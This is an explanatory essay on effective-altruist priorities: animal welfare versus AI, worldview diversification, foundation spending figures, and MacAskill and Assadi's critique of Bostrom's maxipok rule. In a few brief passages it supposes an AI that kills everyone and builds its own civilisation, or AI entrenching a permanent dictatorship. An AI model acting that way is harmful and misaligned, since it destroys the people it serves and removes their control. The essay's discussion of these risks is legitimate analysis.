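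Suppose there is an 80 per cent chance that AI goes well for people and, if it does, a 50 per cent chance that it also goes well for animals, who do well only if people do. The chance of a good result for animals is then 0.80 × 0.50 = 40 per cent. Raising the first probability by one point adds 0.5 points to this, while raising the second by one point adds 0.8. If the two changes cost the same, animals therefore benefit more from work on the second. If the probabilities were instead 50 and 95 per cent, they would benefit more from work on the first, because raising it by one point would add 0.95 points, compared with 0.5 for the second.

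This calculation assumes that a bad result for people is no worse for animals than other bad results. If AI left people rich and free but multiplied factory farms, a donor who gave great weight to animal welfare might think human success had made things worse. Nobody has good evidence on which outcome is more likely, and most people working on AI safety have not studied the question.

### Why not fund only the best cause?

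Suppose a donor gives a 20 per cent probability to the higher welfare ranges and an 80 per cent probability to the view that hens don't matter at all. If the higher ranges are right, cage-free campaigns do about 59 times as much good as bednets, so their expected value is 0.20 × 59, or about 12 times that of bednets. On expected value, the donor should give everything to the campaigns, despite thinking it 80 per cent likely that the gift will achieve nothing of value. By the same reasoning, a small probability of Bostrom's 10⁵² future lives would outweigh the hens.

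In 2016 Holden Karnofsky proposed a different approach, worldview diversification. A worldview here is a set of moral and factual beliefs that tend to go together. People alive now matter most in one worldview, farmed animals also count in another, and the distant future matters most in a third. A foundation divides its money among the worldviews it finds plausible, then spends each share on whatever is the highest priority under that worldview.

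One argument for dividing the money is that most supporters of each worldview would choose to do so if they had to agree on a rule before learning which of them would claim the largest stakes. They would prefer a guaranteed share to a gamble on getting everything or nothing. In practice, a foundation that works in several fields also learns about all of them and can expand quickly in any one. If it instead gave everything to the cause it rated highest, it would have to move its entire budget whenever a new study changed the ranking, and charities that took years to build would close.

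Diminishing returns are another reason to divide money. Suppose returns are logarithmic and, at equal budgets, an extra dollar for hens does four times as much good as one for health. A foundation with $1 billion, and no other donors to consider, does the most good by giving $800 million to hens and $200 million to health, because an extra dollar then does equal good in both. But if the advantage is 400 to one, hens should get over 99 per cent. Some estimates of the good a dollar does differ by a factor of more than 400 between existential risk projects and bednets, so diminishing returns alone can't justify a roughly equal split.

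Critics say that funders who divide their money this way avoid the ranking they claim to respect. In a 2023 essay on the EA Forum, Ariel Simnegar argued that Open Philanthropy should give most of its near-term funding to animal welfare because the estimates favoured it so strongly. If a foundation accepts those estimates but spends mostly on people, it does far less good than it could by its own standards. Separate budgets let a foundation avoid stating how many hens' suffering equals a person's, but the sizes of those budgets still imply an answer.

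Defenders can reply that they don't fully accept the estimates, and that the plausible values for a hen range from almost nothing to nearly a human's. This uncertainty is a good reason not to give everything to one cause, but it doesn't show whether animals should get 5, 25 or 50 per cent. The bargain can't determine that share either until someone decides how plausible each worldview is. Better comparisons could narrow the range, but Clatterbuck and colleagues report that the vast majority of research now compares projects within a single cause.

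Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, tries to make the last dollar in each area do roughly the same amount of good, and moves money if one area does better, according to its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026). Its chief executive, Alexander Berger, admits that it still faces some zero-sum budget decisions between worldviews. According to Coefficient Giving's *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026), Berger sees some extra value in GiveWell's safer grants as a form of diversification, while his colleague Otis Reid thinks the foundation's usual comparison of marginal returns already accounts for that value.

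### What effective altruists say and what donors spend

Ballan, in *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?*, summarises a 2024 survey of about 1,850 respondents. They rated AI risk and global health about equally, and about 70 per cent called each a top or near-top priority. Biosecurity and animal welfare came next. Only AI risk and animal welfare had risen in the ratings since 2022.

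The survey also asked people how they would divide the movement's resources. On average they gave about 37 per cent to near-term work for people, 35 per cent to longtermist work and 24 per cent to near-term work for animals. Those most involved in the movement gave 39 per cent to longtermist work and 30 per cent to near-term work for people, while the less involved gave 30 per cent to longtermist work and 46 per cent to near-term work for people. The respondents chose to take part, so they may not represent everyone in the movement. Agreement with longtermism fell slightly over the two years in which the rating of AI rose, which suggests that some people now worry about AI for the sake of those already alive.

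Respondents don't control the largest budget. Coefficient Giving (2025) had directed more than $4 billion since its founding, most of it from Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) gives these totals:

| Area | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety, security and building the field | $168 million | $351 million | Over $1 billion expected |
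| Biosecurity | $30 million | $65 million | Over $150 million by September |

In March 2026 Berger warned that spending on AI might not rise dramatically that year, but in August alone the foundation committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025. This increase changes the case for further donations. 80,000 Hours once said it might switch to another issue if funding for existential risk grew a hundredfold, and spending on AI safety is set to pass a hundred times its level of about 2017. Yet in 2025 80,000 Hours moved further towards AI, making its main focus helping the world through the arrival of human-level AI, which its staff thought might come by 2030. That could justify the change, but only if the danger or the opportunities for useful work have grown enough to offset the extra funding.

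Funding for global health has grown as well. In July 2026 Coefficient Giving raised its commitment to GiveWell's recommendations for the year from $175 million to $1 billion. The foundation expects many new donors later, so it is spending now while good projects are still cheap. It also thinks that if AI goes well, the world could become so much richer that people need less aid. To spend more, it raised the most it will pay to save a year of healthy life from about $50 to $100. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Scaling Our Global Health & Wellbeing Giving* (2026) calls the increase a one-off surge and warns that the expected donations depend on extremely volatile assets.

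Smith reports in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* that the foundation is on track to give away $2 billion in 2026. Its commitments to AI, biosecurity and GiveWell already exceed that total, probably because some grants pay out over several years.

The gap between stated priorities and spending is widest for animal welfare. At the survey's 24 per cent, animals would get $480 million of a $2 billion budget. The EA Animal Welfare Fund had granted only $4.2 million in 2025, with another $2 million planned by the end of the year. *The $120 million question*, an appeal to donors, says that the four largest animal welfare funds, including Coefficient Giving's, could absorb about $120 million more in a year. Even if Coefficient Giving supplied all of it, that would be only 6 per cent of $2 billion. Part of the gap may therefore reflect a shortage of organisations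 ready to spend the money, although steady funding also allows organisations to grow. Bollard (2026) reports in *The AI Windfall* that people newly rich from AI had already given tens of millions to help farmed animals that year.

Respondents rated biosecurity almost as highly as AI, but Coefficient Giving expects to spend several times as much on AI.

Clatterbuck and colleagues add that work on AI does not fit neatly into any one of global health, animal welfare or existential risk. A donor might fund it to protect people alive today, to prevent the loss of the long-term future, or to stop machines from running ever larger farms. If a foundation counts all of this work as existential risk spending, it will look more committed to the distant future than it is. If it splits the work among three budgets, it may miss projects that serve all three purposes, such as outside checks on powerful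 AI systems.

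## Should preventing catastrophe outrank improving the future in other ways?

Someone who cares most about the distant future can still doubt that preventing existential catastrophe is the best way to improve it. They might instead work on trajectory changes, which are lasting changes in how good the future is, given that no catastrophe occurs. Bostrom's maxipok rule, which is to maximise the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe, leaves such work out. It counts every outcome without a catastrophe as "OK", whether the future is mediocre or the best possible.

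Bostrom offered maxipok as a rule of thumb, not an absolute principle. He thought it would help people set priorities, since altruism is too scarce to spread over many less effective projects. He also distinguished it from maximin, which means choosing the action with the best worst-case outcome. Nobody can remove existential risk entirely. A change in the vacuum of space that began in a remote galaxy a billion years ago might destroy the Earth at any moment, so every action has the same worst case, which is that we are about to die. Under maximin, people should therefore do whatever is best if they are about to die, such as partying, and Bostrom found that conclusion implausible.

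### A safer but worse future

MacAskill and Assadi (2026), in *Beyond Existential Risk*, divide the value of an action into two parts:

**gain in expected value = (Px − Pb)Kb + Px(Kx − Kb)**

Here x is the action and b is a baseline in which the person wastes the time or money instead. Px is the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe if the person does x, and Kx is the expected value of the future if they do x and no catastrophe occurs. Pb and Kb are the same quantities for the baseline. A future with an existential catastrophe has a value of zero. The first term is the action's existential impact, which comes from changing the probability of catastrophe. The second is its trajectory impact, which comes from changing how good the future is if no catastrophe occurs.

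They apply the formula to an imaginary case called "Strong World Government". Small terrorist groups have bioweapons that could kill everyone. A strong world government would lower the risk of extinction this century from 1 per cent to zero, but it would permanently reduce cultural diversity and increase authoritarian control, making civilisation 5 per cent worse at all future times. If the future without it is worth 1:

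**existential impact = (1 − 0.99) × 1 = 0.01**

**trajectory impact = 1 × (0.95 − 1) = −0.05**

Someone following maxipok would support the world government even though it lowers the expected value of the future from 0.99 to 0.95. It would be worth having only if it removed more than 5 percentage points of risk. Under maxipok, the danger that a world government might become a permanent tyranny counts, since that would be an existential catastrophe, but the 5 per cent loss of value is ignored because it is too small to be one.

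### Is the future all or nothing?

Maxipok would still be a good guide if cases like this were rare. MacAskill and Assadi quote Bostrom as writing that the concept of existential risk is most useful if likely scenarios fall fairly sharply into very good ones and very bad ones. They call a strict version of this idea Dichotomy. Under Dichotomy, the future will almost certainly be either nearly worthless or nearly the best possible, and nothing we do can produce anything in between. If every future with a catastrophe had a value between 0 and 1, and every other future a value between 99 and 100, improving a surviving civilisation could add at most one point, while preventing a catastrophe would add about a hundred.

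One reason to believe this is that good civilisations might keep getting better. Bostrom suggested that many would approach the best path over time. MacAskill and Assadi compare the idea to gravity, which captures any object that comes close enough to a planet. As they understand it, a civilisation good enough to achieve 1 per cent of the possible value would end up achieving something like 90 per cent. As a counterexample, they describe an immortal dictator who rules the world and who might learn what is good but not care, or might avoid moral arguments for fear of being persuaded.

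Wealth might help a civilisation converge on good values, because people run out of things to buy for themselves sooner than they run out of ways to help others. Suppose someone gets 100 × ln(x) units of satisfaction from spending x dollars on themselves and 0.001 units from each dollar they give away. After spending $100,000 on themselves, they would get more satisfaction from giving the next dollar away. With $1 million they would give away 90 per cent, and with $1 billion 99.99 per cent. People in a very rich civilisation could therefore devote most of its resources to doing good, even if they only weakly wanted to.

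MacAskill and Assadi reply that some selfish wishes have no such limit. A person might collect galaxies as others collect stamps, or many people might each want to be the richest. Generous people can also be wrong about what is good, and might fill space with temples to their god. The point about moral error is more damaging, because wealth gives people more power to act on their moral views without making those views more accurate.

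Dichotomy might also be true if value has a low ceiling that most surviving civilisations would come near. MacAskill and Assadi describe a "common-sense utopia" in which 100 billion happy, free people are alive at any one time, without war or environmental destruction. Few of us would exchange it for a 0.1 per cent chance of something even better and a 99.9 per cent chance of extinction. In the online discussion *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests* (Tremlett, 2025), MacAskill found it problematic to prefer even a 10 per cent chance of a similar utopia 20 times the size, with extinction otherwise, to the guaranteed one. Yet someone who values every happy life equally must think that gamble twice as good as the guaranteed utopia.

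The ceiling would have to be low enough for most futures to come near it, but high enough that today's world hasn't already reached it. Suffering is a more serious problem because it seems to have no matching limit. A hell ten times as large seems about ten times as bad. Terrible futures would then differ greatly in value, and making one less terrible could be worth a great deal. The reachable universe has about 10²² star systems, so the worst possible future could be more than 10²² times as bad as the common-sense utopia is good. Unless the chance of such a future were minuscule, human survival would be bad in expectation, and maxipok would be the wrong rule.

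A third argument for Dichotomy is that a few uses of resources might be far better than all the others. MacAskill and Assadi call the best use "valorium". If pleasure is the only good, valorium is whatever produces the most pleasure per unit of energy. If other likely uses are less than a thousandth as good on average, a future without valorium is almost worthless by comparison.

The evidence from human experience is mixed. Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of love's ecstasy. In one survey, more than half of respondents said their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as the next. But perceived brightness and loudness rise roughly with the logarithm of physical intensity, and pleasure may do the same. MacAskill and Assadi ask readers to compare ten years as good as the best experiences of their lives with three days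 of the best experience possible, followed by neutral years. Three days is about 1/1,200 of ten years, so anyone who prefers the ten years values the best possible experience at less than 1,200 times the best they have had. Other kinds of beings might feel much greater joy, and the two authors remain undecided.

### Divided resources and uncertainty

Even if valorium exists, different groups might control different parts of space. Suppose one group has 20 per cent of the resources and uses them in the best way, while the rest get a thousandth as much value from theirs. The future is then worth about 20 per cent of the maximum, which is close to neither worthless nor the best possible. Raising the first group's share to 21 per cent would make the whole future about 5 per cent better without preventing any catastrophe. This is a strong argument against Dichotomy. However, if thousands of independent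 groups shared the resources, their good and bad choices might average out, leaving little for anyone to influence.

MacAskill and Assadi also argue that uncertainty counts against Dichotomy. Someone who gives it a 50 per cent chance can still spread the other half of their probability over the whole range of value, from a worthless future to the best one. An advocate could answer that Dichotomy should count for more because more is at stake if it is true, but philosophers have no agreed way to compare stakes between moral theories. That answer also leads to fanaticism. If a theory on which valorium is 1,000 times as good as other things outweighs a likelier one on which it is 10 times as good, then a theory on which it is 100,000 times as good may outweigh both, and so on without end.

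Uncertainty is a reason to expect that the future might be middling, but it doesn't help us tell which actions would improve a middling future.

### Do smaller changes last?

An improvement that fades will hardly matter over a billion years. Suppose a reform makes civilisation 1 per cent better but has a 1 per cent chance of ending each century, so that it lasts about 100 centuries on average. In a future of 10 million centuries, it adds:

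**0.01 × 100 / 10,000,000 = 10⁻⁷ of the total value**

Lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point would add about 100,000 times as much, provided survival secured that whole future.

According to MacAskill and Assadi, even if only extinction had lasting effects, the right rule would be to maximise the chance that some civilisation originating on Earth survives, rather than maxipok. An AI that killed everyone and built its own civilisation would satisfy this rule, so the rule would not support work on AI alignment.

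They expect some smaller changes to be permanent. Advanced AI could enforce a constitution indefinitely, or a dictatorship. Groups that settle star systems might also keep them forever, because an attacker would have to cross light years to reach them, and the defenders could put up clouds of dust or threaten to destroy whatever the attacker wanted. The first division of space might then be final, and earlier events could affect who takes part in it. For example, a dictator might use ten years in power to secure another 20, and by then have AI that could make the regime permanent.

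Mogensen asked MacAskill in the 2025 discussion whether his case depended on such a lock-in happening soon. MacAskill thought lock-in this century was quite a bit more likely than extinction. He put the chance of passing a point of no return towards the extinction of all Earth-originating intelligent life at roughly 1 to 5 per cent. Mogensen's gut reaction was that extinction was at least as likely as lock-in, though he hadn't thought about it much. Extinction is permanent without a mechanism to sustain it, which favours work on survival. But preventing it has lasting value only if later risks become very low, so the lasting value of both kinds of work depends on the future becoming stable.

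### Surviving and flourishing

MacAskill (2025), in *Introducing Better Futures*, began a series of essays on making good futures better. *Supplement* (MacAskill, 2026) gives the model behind them:

**expected value of the future ≈ S × F**

*Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?* (MacAskill, 2025) calculates the expected value of the future by multiplying two quantities. S, for Surviving, is the probability of avoiding a near-total loss of value this century. F, for Flourishing, is the expected value of the future if we do avoid it. The paper uses 80 per cent for S and 10 per cent of the best feasible value for F, which gives 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08. Making survival certain would raise this to 0.10, a gain of 0.02. Achieving the best feasible future whenever we survive would raise it to 0.80, a gain of 0.72, which is 36 times as large.

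This shows how much room there is for improvement, but not how easy it would be to achieve. Raising F from 10 to 10.1 per cent adds as much as raising S from 80 to 80.8 per cent, and nobody has measured the cost of either. The 10 per cent figure is also a guess, and it would be much higher if there were a low limit on how good a future could be.

Defenders of maxipok can reply that many failures to flourish already count as existential catastrophes. A civilisation permanently stuck at 5 per cent of what it could have achieved has lost most of its potential, and Bostrom might call it a flawed realization. If most lock-ins we could foresee and influence are this drastic, preventing them is already part of following maxipok.

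This reply depends on comparing the outcome with the best possible future. If the future is worth, in expectation, only 8 per cent of the best possible future's value, a lock-in at 8 per cent leaves the future's expected value unchanged, so it wouldn't be a catastrophe under Greaves's definition. Maxipok is easier to defend with Bostrom's broader definition, but it then includes much of the work MacAskill recommends. The remaining disagreement is about smaller losses, like the 5 per cent in the world-government case.

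### The debate of March 2025

EA Forum users debated from 17 to 23 March 2025 whether an extra person or dollar would do more good by reducing the chance of extinction than by improving the futures in which we survive (*Existential Choices Debate Week*). The organisers' round-up, *Best of*, presents the final vote only as an image. Even a precise tally would be hard to interpret, because "extinction" meant the end of all Earth-originating intelligent life. An AI civilisation that had replaced humanity could count as survival, so most AI safety work fell under improving the future. One participant, William Kiely, wrote in *Discussion Thread* (Tremlett, 2025) that he had ignored this definition when he voted.

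Toby Tremlett, who ran the event, doubted that anyone knew how to improve the long-term future. He was also uneasy about shaping it, because visions he would have accepted a century ago would probably seem bad to him now. He thought most moral views favour preventing extinction, and he knew of no other plan for the future with such wide support. Michael St Jules, who sees no value in creating future beings for their own sake, favoured improving the future because doing so could affect far more beings than extinction would kill.

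Wide agreement makes work on survival easier, but it also makes other people more likely to pay for it. MacAskill estimated from the official valuation of a life that Americans would pay vast sums to make extinction slightly less likely. Tremlett objected that officials designed the valuation for much smaller choices. MacAskill didn't expect governments to spend such sums, so his estimate is weak evidence that work on survival will find other funders. He expected almost nobody to pay to ensure that distant star systems are put to good use, and thought this neglect mattered more than the difficulty of the work. He had once been very sceptical that anyone could reduce the risk of an AI takeover, but believed he had been proved wrong.

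Tyler John, a grantmaker who took part in the discussion, described trajectory changes as long-term power grabs by people with particular values, though he called this view cynical and oversimplified. The objection is serious when people try to lock in their own ideals, but weaker against some of the measures that MacAskill and Assadi suggest, such as requiring governments to renew major treaties periodically, temporarily banning claims to resources in space, and preventing any one country or company from controlling advanced AI. These measures leave more of the choice to other people, so a donor can support them without knowing which values are best.

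### A rule of thumb or a strict rule?

MacAskill and Assadi test a stricter rule than the one Bostrom proposed. In their version, whenever the stakes for the distant future are highest, an action close to the best overall must also be close to the best at reducing existential risk. For example, any action with 90 per cent of the greatest possible overall impact might need at least 88 per cent of the greatest possible existential impact. A few important exceptions would refute this rule, but not a rule of thumb, which only has to lead to better decisions than the alternatives.

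MacAskill and Assadi propose working instead on "grand challenges", events where people's decisions could change the expected value of the future by at least 0.1 per cent. These would include the largest existential risks as well as decisions about the rights of digital minds or the ownership of space. This category better describes what matters, but it is harder to use. A donor can be fairly confident that preventing the release of a deadly virus makes extinction less likely, but nobody can reliably tell whether a particular law on digital minds would make the next billion years 0.1 per cent better or worse.
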